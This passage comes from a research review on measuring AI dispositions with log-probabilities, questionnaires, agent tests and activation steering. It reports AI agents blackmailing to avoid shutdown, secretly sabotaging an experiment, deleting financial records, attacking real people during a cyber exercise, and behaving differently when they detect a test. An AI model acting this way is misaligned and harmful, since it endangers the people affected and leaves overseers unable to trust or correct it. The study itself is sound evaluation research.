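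Dividing by the number of tokens removes the direct effect of length. After this correction, the agreement between reply probabilities and questionnaires fell further, to −.04 and −.16 for values, and was .17 and .14 for traits. Length alone therefore does not explain the gap between the two kinds of test. But two reasonable scoring rules produced clearly different results for values, which casts doubt on the reliability of the reply scores.

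The labels are another source of noise. About 46 people rated each reply, and with so few raters, chance alone produces a correlation of .30 or more about 2% of the time. Across the 7,800 pairings of 520 replies with 15 possible labels, that would give about 170 accidental labels. Value Portrait has 514 labels, so up to a third of them could be wrong.

The human ratings help to separate the two readings. Song and colleagues assigned the labels using half of the raters, then tested them on the average ratings from the other half. For values, the labels explained 8.4% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 2.3% by chance. The same labels explained only 2.2% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities, and 2.1% after correction for length. The replies and their value labels therefore contain a pattern that is detectable in people's ratings but not in the models' log-probabilities.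 For personality traits, even the human ratings showed no significant pattern, so we can conclude little from the lack of one in the models.

People's questionnaire answers also predicted which replies other raters with similar profiles would identify with. The effect was real but tiny, with a partial correlation of .06 for values and .03 for traits at the level of single ratings. So even in people, questionnaire answers only weakly predict the reaction to any one reply, although averages over many replies could show a stronger link.

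The human comparison is limited in a way that favors the defender, because the raters judged how well a finished reply matched their own thinking, which is closer to a self-report than to writing a reply. A log-probability reflects how likely the model is to produce those exact words, incidental phrasing included. It would be fairer to have the models rate the same finished replies. If their ratings also showed the pattern, the problem would lie in using the probability of an exact text.

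The reply probabilities contain more than random noise, because instruction tuning changed the ten value scores in similar ways in all four pairs of models (average cosine .78). These changes were unrelated to the changes on the questionnaire (−.10). A general shift toward a certain style would be enough to produce the similarity across models, because every model scored the same replies.

The evidence against the questionnaires is stronger than the evidence for the reply probabilities. The rewriting experiment shows that the answers are consistent partly because of how the items are worded. The study does not show that a model with a high reply score for power writes more power-oriented replies. In all eight models, power ranked higher by reply probability than on the long questionnaire, but it is too early to conclude that models hide a preference for power when asked about it directly.

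### Why linguists trust log-probabilities

Linguists have good evidence that log-probabilities can measure what a model knows about language. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing this knowledge. One is to test it directly, by giving the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and checking whether "are" is more probable than "is" as the next word. The other is to quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model with perfect access to its own predictions would give the same probabilities both times.

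Hu and Levy tested six models on four tasks, from predicting the last word of a sentence to choosing the better of two sentences. Measuring log-probabilities directly worked as well as or better than asking the models questions in nearly every case. The results of the two methods also correlated less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy relate this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. A wrong answer to a question about grammar may only show that the model couldn't report its grammatical knowledge.

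Hu and Levy used probabilities in both of their methods, although the title of their paper suggests a comparison between probabilities and written answers. When they asked a model whether a sentence was good English, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The methods differed in whether the model continued a text or answered a question about it, which resembles the difference between a scenario item and a self-report item. The results support reading a model's probabilities in the situation itself rather than asking it about the situation, but not reading the probability of an option letter on a questionnaire.

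*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for world knowledge. It tested three 7B models on pairs of sentences such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The more plausible sentence got the higher probability in 91–93% of these pairs, in both base and instruction-tuned models. The same was true of 71–82% of harder pairs, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny, where people were right 95% of the time. When the models were instead asked about plausibility, two of the three did no better than chance on any of the questions.

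Log-probability wasn't always more accurate than asking the model a question. On the nanny pairs, the instruction-tuned Mistral model scored 84% when Kauf and colleagues asked it to choose the more plausible sentence, and 73% by log-probability. But when they asked another question about the same sentences, it scored at chance. A good question can give better results than log-probability, but testers have to know which question is good, and when they measure a disposition they have no correct answers to check against.

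A second experiment by Kauf and colleagues helps to explain the trouble with long replies. The sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd unless an earlier sentence explains that the girl dressed up as a canary. The researchers tested whether this explanation made the sentence more probable than an unhelpful sentence about a cute child did. It made the single word "beak" more probable in 90–99% of cases, but the whole sentence in only 76–84%. Once the surprising word had appeared, the models gave the following words about the same probability as they would have with the explanation. In a hundred-word reply, the other words can likewise obscure the few that show a disposition.

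Linguists mostly avoid this problem by using minimal pairs, which are texts that differ only in the feature under test, so the effects of length and common wording largely cancel out. The Value Portrait replies, however, differ from each other in almost every word. A tester of power-seeking could use a minimal pair of replies to the administrator, such as "Thanks, I'll accept the offer" and "Thanks, I'll decline the offer". The difference in log-probability would then depend on one word. To correct for "accept" being more common than "decline", the tester could subtract the difference in log-probability between the same two replies to an innocent offer. The result would still cover only replies that begin this way.

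The distinction between competence and performance applies differently to dispositions than to grammar. A model can encode grammatical knowledge that its answers don't reflect, so log-probabilities may measure that knowledge more accurately than the answers do. But if log-probabilities indicate a preference for power that never appears in the model's replies or actions under any conditions, the model doesn't have that disposition.

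### Estimating rare behavior

Log-probabilities have their clearest advantage where written replies are too few to count. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the general problem. A model *M* receives inputs *x* from a known distribution *D*, and a test *C* gives 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to estimate

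P(behavior) = P(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1), with *x* drawn from *D*

when this number is too small to find by sampling. They studied very small models and asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice on random inputs. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and the researchers established them with about four billion samples. Methods limited to about 65,000 runs of the model still gave useful estimates. The best of them searched for inputs that made the token more likely and then corrected for having searched.

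Jones and colleagues applied the idea to misaligned choices by a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled output shows the target behavior. Most queries have a low elicitation probability, so much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. A developer who expects 100,000 queries wants to know *Q*(100,000), but may have tested only 1,000.

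Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests how to fill the gap. For many distributions, the top end follows a simple law. In this case it takes the form

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants that Jones and colleagues estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the negative log-probability by the same factor. Suppose that one system prompt in 100 gives a power-seeking choice a probability of at least 5%, and one in 1,000 gives it at least 10%. The negative logarithms are 3.00 and 2.30, so the factor is 0.77. Multiplying by it again gives 1.77 for one prompt in 10,000, which is a probability of 17%. For one in 100,000, the forecast is 26%.

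To test such forecasts, the researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts that made the model an assistant in fields such as sales, medicine and law. They combined these with 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying the model's own weights or other important information elsewhere. They started the model's answer with "My answer is option (" and measured the probability of the letter for the misaligned option. So the behavior they forecast was a first-token score with a prefilled answer.

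The new method used 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a baseline that fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all tested prompts. The baseline is worse because ordinary prompts, which make up most of the data, determine its curve. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety test, and the baseline's forecasts were too low about 90% of the time, compared with about 25% for the new method.

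The method's advantage over the baseline was smaller in harder cases, where no tested prompt had made the misaligned option the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, and the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined ten questions about the same kind of action into one score, the errors were about equal, at 0.07 and 0.06. A combined score comes closer to measuring a disposition than a score on a single question does, so the method's success on single questions doesn't show that it improves forecasts of dispositions.

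Jones and colleagues caution that their questions were few and synthetic, and that multiple-choice answers might not reflect what the model does on more open-ended prompts. Some of the options are also only mildly worrying. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model counts as power-seeking if it prefers creating new policies to analyzing data for existing ones. The forecasts show that the extremes of a likelihood-based score follow a regular pattern across system prompts, but not that the prompts with the highest scores would also produce the most power-seeking in free text.

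Angell and colleagues use free replies instead of fixed answers. They modify the model to make the behavior more common, sample its replies, and use another model to judge which ones show the behavior. They then weight each reply by how much less likely the original model is to write it. If half of the modified model's replies are sycophantic, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those, the original model's rate is 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. For sycophancy and hallucination, this method needed about 5% as many samples as ordinary counting.

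This method uses log-probabilities as weights and identifies the behavior from the written text, so it keeps much of the efficiency of probabilities without depending on one wording of the answer. It requires a very accurate judge and access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, its mistakes can outnumber the true cases ten to one for a behavior that occurs in one reply in 10,000.

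The rates also depend heavily on the prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often twelve models produce extremely long replies, and their estimates varied substantially with the method of generating the prompts. They treat such a probability as a property of the model and the set of prompts together, and warn against reading it as a rate in real use. The same caution applies to the 100,000 system prompts of Jones and colleagues, because the tested model wrote them all from a list of fields and tones, and real developers may write quite different ones.

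## Do answers to short questions predict what the same model does as an agent?

A likelihood-based score covers one reply at most, while an agent may work for a whole day, read hundreds of messages and files, and run commands that nobody can undo. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that testers have little reason to expect a model's answers to predict its actions, even though the same model produces both. Since then, a security incident in Britain has given researchers a chance to compare what models said about an attack with whether they carried it out.

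### The argument about scaffolds

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticize tests that give a model a short description of a situation, usually with a few fixed answers, and infer a broad tendency such as safety from the reply. The invented power-seeking item is one such test. They argue that the claim that a model is safe covers a very wide range of behavior, because a safe model tends not to cause harm wherever people use it, and a few harmful acts can outweigh many harmless ones. A questionnaire directly samples almost none of that range, so its answers support the claim only if two generalizations hold.

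Scaffold-generalization means that the model's answers about described situations carry over to what it does in real ones when a scaffold gives it tools and memory. It fails if a model declines control of the company's servers on the test item but takes control when it runs as the company's database agent and finds the offer in its inbox. Situation-generalization means that the model's behavior in some real situations carries over to the other relevant ones. It fails if the agent declines the offer in its inbox but takes control of a hospital's network. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on scaffolds, which they think researchers have neglected. Their criticism doesn't apply to tests with other aims, such as measuring how well a model predicts people's moral judgments.

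Their next premise is that answering a question differs from acting as an agent in inputs, outputs, interaction and internal processing. In their example of inputs, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and has to say whether it will. An agent in the same position would find a cheerful email about an upgrade that doesn't mention copying. The agent would have to come up with the plan to copy itself, while the model answering the questionnaire only has to judge it.

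An agent has more options than a model answering a short question, and it can also reach a harmful result through steps that each look harmless.

Interaction matters because an agent acts many times. If each step had a probability *p* of being harmful, independently of the others, the probability of at least one harmful step in *n* steps would be

P(at least one harmful step) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a behavior has a 0.1% probability at each of 500 independent steps, the probability that it occurs at least once is 39%, although 0.1% would look reassuring on a single question. Real steps are not independent, because the agent sees the results of its earlier steps. It may notice and correct a mistake, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which models made more mistakes once their earlier output contained some.

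A scaffold can prompt a model to plan and reason in ways that a short question does not, and such differences in internal processing can even make agents safer. In other cited research, training models to reason about written safety rules before responding reduced covert behavior.

A model's answers can predict what it does as an agent without resembling it, as long as the two vary together. A cholesterol test, for example, helps predict heart attacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young therefore go a little too far when they say that behavior would have to stay the same along all four dimensions for answers to carry over to agents. This is true if a tester wants to infer an agent's behavior directly from its answers. Otherwise, the four differences are a reason to ask for evidence of the link, but they don't rule it out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest that people who use questionnaires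 as safety tests should supply that evidence.

### Refusing in chat and complying as an agent

Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is about ability. In one study, a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. In another, a scaffold raised the share of machine-learning contest solutions that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%. These effects are large, but a model that gets better at such tasks doesn't necessarily become more inclined to seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also argue that people would have little reason to build scaffolds if a model's plain answers already revealed what effects the scaffolds would have. But people build scaffolds so that a model can do things like book a flight, and its answer to a question might still reveal which flight it would choose.

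Comparisons of refusals come closer to measuring a disposition. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried out the same actions as agents, even without a jailbreak. Kumar and colleagues found much the same with agents that operate a web browser. These results are direct evidence that a scaffold can change how a model responds to a harmful request.

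However, these experiments measure whether a model obeys a user with bad intentions, which is a different disposition from seeking power on its own initiative. They also show only that models refuse less often as agents than in chat, and a chat test could still rank models correctly. Suppose three models refuse 99%, 95% and 90% of harmful requests in chat, and 60%, 40% and 20% as agents. The chat test would greatly overestimate how often each model refuses as an agent, but it would put the three in the right order.

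In the best-known experiment on harm that nobody requested, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that agents from all the leading developers would blackmail employees of a simulated company to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases, although the users' requests were harmless. To show that questionnaires fail, we would also need the same models' answers to questions about blackmail. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence from these comparisons preliminary, along with a related finding that safety training can work in chat but not in agents.

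### Newer models in simulated workplaces

The blackmail figure is now out of date. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). They looked for other failures in models from six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found several.

In one simulated workplace, an agent at an AI company objected to an experiment on AI models, lost the argument, and had to run it anyway. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 hid any interference, in one run. Open interference was much more common. In 5 to 13 of their 20 runs, nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team.

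In another scenario, the founder of a failed startup asks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to help close the company. In one run, the model sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It later edited a file to remove the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder. It refused the founder's request to rewrite board minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment. In another run, it identified the problem with the figure and refused to send it.

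A questionnaire item would probably describe the whole scheme in one paragraph, so it would test whether the model refuses to help with obvious fraud. The agent had to piece the scheme together from company files while handling a series of requests, some of which looked like ordinary office work. It did refuse to rewrite the minutes, but only after most of the damage had been done.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They wrote the scenarios in search of failures and tailored some details to particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version that would make a model fail. They also ran each model only 20 times. Gemini's 11 hidden interventions in 20 runs give a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 74%, and a model with no hidden interventions in 20 runs could have a true rate of up to 16%.

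### What models said about an attack and what they did

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

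During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as simulated characters. If it had good reason to think they were simulated, the attack would reflect a factual mistake more than recklessness. To find out whether it did, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the run in a simulation without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

Scaffolds commonly replace an agent's history with a summary when it gets too long, and the model continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary at the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They then inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the internet connection was real. They gave the model each edited summary and either let it continue its task for up to 50 turns or asked it questions about the maintainer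 and the scope of the exercise.

After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. It attacked less often only when the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition therefore changed its actions far more than the fact that it would be harming a real person did.

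The replay removes one of the four differences between answering and acting. The model answered the questions and continued the task from the same summary, so missing background information can't explain why its actions didn't match its answers. The mismatch appeared when the model had to pursue a goal instead of giving an opinion.

One possible cause of this difference is that a direct question makes the model consider harm, which it may never do while busy with a task as an agent. In the runs in which they attacked, the models mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in their reasoning only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. The wording of the power-seeking item also makes the model consider harm.

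Biased reasoning seems to be another cause. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model. One was that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding tools, but human programmers use those tools too. Every invalid reason they found, in any model, favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

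In September 2026, Anthropic reported the same bias after a separate series of incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated during its run that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then showed fresh copies of the model single outputs from that run, without the preceding history, and the copies were much more likely to interpret them as evidence of a real system. So a short question can get a more accurate answer than the agent reaches during its work, because it leaves out the history and the goal that distort the agent's judgment. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

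Other models also showed the gap between words and actions seen in Mythos 5. In the replay, every model except Claude Opus 5.5 (six of the seven) frequently attacked under conditions in which it said that attacking would harm real people. However, the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

The replay is limited evidence about disposition tests because it starts when Mythos 5 is already about to submit the code. Its 100% attack rate therefore measures how often the model continues an attack, not how often it starts one. In the original exercise, the model took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. The questions also asked the model to judge harm and scope, not to predict what it would do next. A model could judge an act harmful and correctly predict that it would do it anyway. The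 result therefore counts most directly against tests that infer how a model will act from its moral judgments.

Järviniemi and colleagues used written answers, so they didn't test likelihood-based scores directly. But reading probabilities would hardly have helped with these questions. If a model almost always says that an attack would harm a real person, the probability of that answer is close to 1, and a tester who reads the probability will be as falsely reassured as one who reads the text.

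### Could the answers still rank models?

A score that misestimates how often agents misbehave could still identify the models that misbehave most. In a larger test, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't try, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

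| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
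| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The replay's questions about harm could not have produced this ranking, because all seven models consistently said that attacking would cause harm. Probabilities might do better, because they can separate a model that gives the approved answer 99.9% of the time from one that gives it 95% of the time. The replay doesn't show whether such small differences would match the differences in conduct.

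Questions that test how a model handles evidence may predict its behavior as an agent better than questions about its values. Mythos 5 gave the most invalid reasons when asked about the maintainer, and it also attacked most often. Anthropic found a similar pattern with a separate test of biased reasoning. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning among Anthropic's production models, and in a simulated version of one of Anthropic's incidents, they took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But both comparisons involve few models, and it is easier to pick out one extreme model than to rank the rest.

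A proper test of the fourth link would measure how closely scores correlate with actions across many models or many matching situations. The comparison between chat and agents shows that the average level of bad behavior can change, and the replay shows that a model can commit an act it condemns. Neither result gives the size of the correlation, and both are compatible with a weak positive correlation or none.

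### Why agent tests are an imperfect yardstick

A weak correlation between scores and agents' actions could come from errors in the agent tests rather than in the scores. In the table, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of 0%, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because of practical obstacles, and might attack if the attack were easier. A low rate can therefore reflect a lack of ability or opportunity rather than a good disposition. Opus 4.8 often filled its context window before the exercise ended, so its rate of 8% might have been higher in a longer test.

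The results also vary greatly between tests. Opus 5 attempted a delivery in 1% of runs in the 100 exercises but took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's simulation. The two tests counted different acts in different situations, so a score that predicted one result well could be badly wrong about the other.

A single run is even less informative. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that its target was real. But when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same run, it continued the attack in most cases, so the original run alone would have overstated the model's caution.

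Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, is harder to deal with than any of these problems. It can make a test overestimate the danger, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things that it wouldn't do to real people. It can also make a test underestimate the danger, because a model that suspects its own conduct is being tested may behave better than usual.

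In Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32% is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as people intend, in only 2% of runs. But when the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it identified this purpose 45% of the time. Anthropic's newer models were much more aware of the purpose and attacked far less, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

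The effect could be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models each attack in 40% of the runs they take to be real and 2% of the runs they recognize as tests, but one recognizes 2% of tests and the other 96%. The first would attack in about 39% of test runs and the second in about 4%.

measured rate of the first model = 0.98 × 40% + 0.02 × 2% ≈ 39%

measured rate of the second model = 0.04 × 40% + 0.96 × 2% ≈ 3.5%

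The second model looks eleven times as safe, although the two would behave identically in situations that they take to be real.

Awareness at this level already occurs. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that considers this possibility doesn't necessarily believe it or act on it, so the figure doesn't measure how much its behavior changed. In the simulated workplace, Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible evaluation and in 4 of the other 8. This difference is too small to support any conclusion.

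Another measure, based on a model's internal activity, is meant to show whether awareness of being tested affects behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a measured rate of misbehavior for awareness.

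Evaluation awareness can also make a questionnaire look more valid than it is. A model can recognize a multiple-choice question about power as a test at least as easily as it can a simulated workplace. If it behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, it will do well on both the questionnaire and the agent test. The two results will then agree, but they won't predict what the model does when it believes nobody is testing it. Campbell and Fiske's warning about shared methods applies here, even though the questionnaire asks for lettered answers and the agent test involves using tools.

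Records of real use would avoid much of this problem, but serious incidents are rare, and most known ones happened during tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many from evaluations and training, and found no incidents as severe as the four it had already identified. Four incidents are far too few to correlate with a score.

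## When training or steering moves the score, does behavior move with it?

Serious incidents are too rare to correlate with a score, but researchers can deliberately change a model and check whether its score and behavior change together.

Changing a model and checking whether its score and behavior move together is a stronger test than a correlation between models. If two models differ in both their power-seeking scores and their behavior, a disposition could be the cause, but so could size, training data or awareness of being tested. When a researcher changes one thing inside a single model, most of these other possible causes stay fixed. If the same disposition leads a model to choose option A on the lettered item and to take control of the company's servers, changing that disposition should change both.

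Training or steering can change both a model's score and its behavior, or it can change only the score, much as a match held under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. Even if both change, they may not share a cause, because a crude intervention can alter several things at once. A good experiment therefore also tests a random change of the same size, which should not have the same effect.

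### How activation steering works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Contrastive activation addition, a common form of steering, finds the direction in which these numbers differ when the model gives one kind of answer instead of another.

The researcher starts with a few hundred two-option items. For each one, the model reads the question followed by the answer that shows the behavior, and the researcher records the activations *h*⁺ at the answer. The model then reads the same question with the opposite answer, which gives *h*⁻. The steering vector is the average difference:

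*v* = average of (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻)

Each pair shares a question, so the topic largely cancels out. The effect of the letters also cancels if the answer that shows the behavior is "A" about as often as "B". When the model answers a new question, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activations *x* in the same layer:

*x*′ = *x* + *αv*

A positive *α* pushes the model toward the behavior and a negative *α* pushes it away. Studies usually measure the effect by comparing a first-token score with its value at *α* = 0. This score is the share of the probability on the letter of the answer that shows the behavior.

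The shift in this share depends on its starting value. Suppose steering adds 1.39 to the log-odds of accepting control of the servers. A share of 20% then rises to 50%, but a share of 98% rises only to 99.5%. A small shift near 0% or 100% can therefore reflect the same change in log-odds as a large shift in the middle.

### From option letters to free text

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied this method to seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and a survival instinct. The four models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Many of the items came from the same model-written collection as the Advanced AI Risk questions, so they may share some of those questions' faults.

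Steering reliably shifted the share in the intended direction on new items, by an average of 12.4 percentage points, almost exactly as much as on the items Raj used to choose the settings. Random vectors of the same length shifted it by about 0.1 points, so the effect came from the particular steering vector and not from disturbing the model.

Raj then froze the settings and had the models write free replies to 24 prompts for each of three behaviors. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each reply showed the behavior, without knowing which model had written the reply or how Raj had steered that model.

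| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose in the expected order. Refusal fell when Raj steered against it but didn't rise when Raj steered toward it, although 2.62 was below the top of the scale. Hallucination increased slightly when Raj steered in either direction.

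The hallucination result is the most useful for judging the score, because the same steering carried over to new two-option questions. On 150 items from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share moved in the intended direction in seven of eight combinations of model and direction. The steering therefore still mostly worked when the questions changed, but it had no effect when the models wrote an answer instead of choosing one. A tester who checked the score only against other two-option tests would have missed this.

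Damage to the models may explain why hallucination rose in both directions. Raj had chosen settings that lowered scores on three tests of knowledge and common sense by at most about three percentage points. But at these settings, accuracy on a separate math test fell by 10 points on average, and the models became worse at predicting ordinary text. A slightly impaired model could make more false statements whichever way the researcher steers it. A two-option score would not reflect damage that affected both options about equally.

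Steering visibly damaged some replies. Llama 3.1 never finished 7 of its 24 replies when Raj steered it away from refusal, and 5 of 24 when Raj steered it toward hallucination. Raj left these prompts out of the model's ratings, so its averages for refusal and hallucination omit some of the strongest effects of steering. Raj also didn't check the judge's ratings against human ratings, and 24 prompts are few for a claim about a disposition.

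The success with sycophancy is also narrow. The items and the free-text prompts covered the same two subjects, politics and research on language technology. When Raj built a vector from one subject and tested it on the other with two-option items, the typical effect was a little under half as large as on the original subject, even among cases where the original effect was clear. The free-text prompts also mostly concern agreement with a user's stated opinion. Huang and Zhang found that a model's tendency to yield to an opinion barely predicts its tendency to yield to a challenge.

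### Is it the same intervention in both formats?

An earlier comparison seems more favorable to likelihood-based scores. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tested four ways of computing a steering vector in a 7B Llama chat model. Averaging the differences worked best on all seven behaviors in the multiple-choice test. When the model wrote free answers, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10, averaging ranked first on four behaviors and second on the other three. The multiple-choice test was therefore a fairly good way to choose a steering method.

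The scores were much less informative about which behaviors the method changes. The table shows the difference between steering toward and away from each behavior, using averaged differences.

| Behavior | Shift in letter probability (percentage points) | Shift in free-text rating |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 64 | 0.40 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 61 | 2.28 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 55 | 0.22 |
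| Self-awareness | 50 | 0.76 |
| Survival instinct | 40 | 0.89 |
| Wealth-seeking | 36 | 0.44 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision-theory puzzle) | 33 | 2.66 |

All seven ratings moved in the intended direction, which is evidence in the scores' favor. But refusal had the largest shift in letter probability and one of the smallest in free text, while one-boxing showed the reverse. The rank correlation between the two sets of shifts is −.46, which is compatible with no relationship given only seven behaviors.

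The two columns also come from different interventions. In the multiple-choice test, Im and Li chose the best steering strength for each behavior. For free text, they used a fixed strength and built new vectors from written answers instead of letters. The table can't show whether a vector that changes the letter answers would also change the free text, which is what Raj tested.

The average shift also hides items that moved the wrong way. Im and Li looked separately at the items on which the unsteered model already favored the answer that showed the behavior. Steering toward the behavior made that answer less likely on these items for all seven behaviors, by as much as 53 points for survival instinct. The average rose only because the other items gained more. If the vector simply strengthened a disposition, it should not have made the answer less likely where the model already favored it.

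Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, give an example of a steering vector that worked when the model chose between lettered answers but not when it wrote its own. They steered a Llama 2 chat model toward corrigibility and asked it to authorize a change to its programming that would make its tone more formal. The model chose to authorize the change when given two lettered options, but when asked without them, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorization.

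This is one prompt, but it suggests why Im and Li had more success with corrigibility. Pres and colleagues took their vector from lettered answers, while Im and Li took theirs from written-out ones. A vector from lettered answers may partly encode how the model handles lettered questions about corrigibility. Comparing the two vectors at the same strength would settle this.

Pres and colleagues propose four requirements for tests of steering. The test should resemble the setting in which people will use the model, take the model's probabilities into account, allow comparisons between behaviors, and include the unsteered model as a baseline. Their method gives the model open-ended prompts with two continuations, one that shows the behavior and one that opposes it, and measures how steering changes the likelihood of each. For corrigibility, steering made the opposing continuations somewhat less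 likely but didn't make the matching ones more likely. A score based on the matching continuation's share of the two probabilities would have combined these effects into one number.

Their requirement about probabilities is a good argument for keeping log-probabilities in such tests, because a single reply may not show that steering has changed what a model is likely to write. They steered a model toward short-term rewards and had it complete a sentence about taking a new car now or waiting a year for a better one. The model chose to wait in its written completion, but the next-word probabilities were 0.39 for "latter", which meant waiting, and 0.39 for "immediate", which had not been among the ten most likely words before steering.

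However, their method scores fixed texts by GPT-4 instead of the model's own replies, so the score still depends on one wording even though the option letters are gone.

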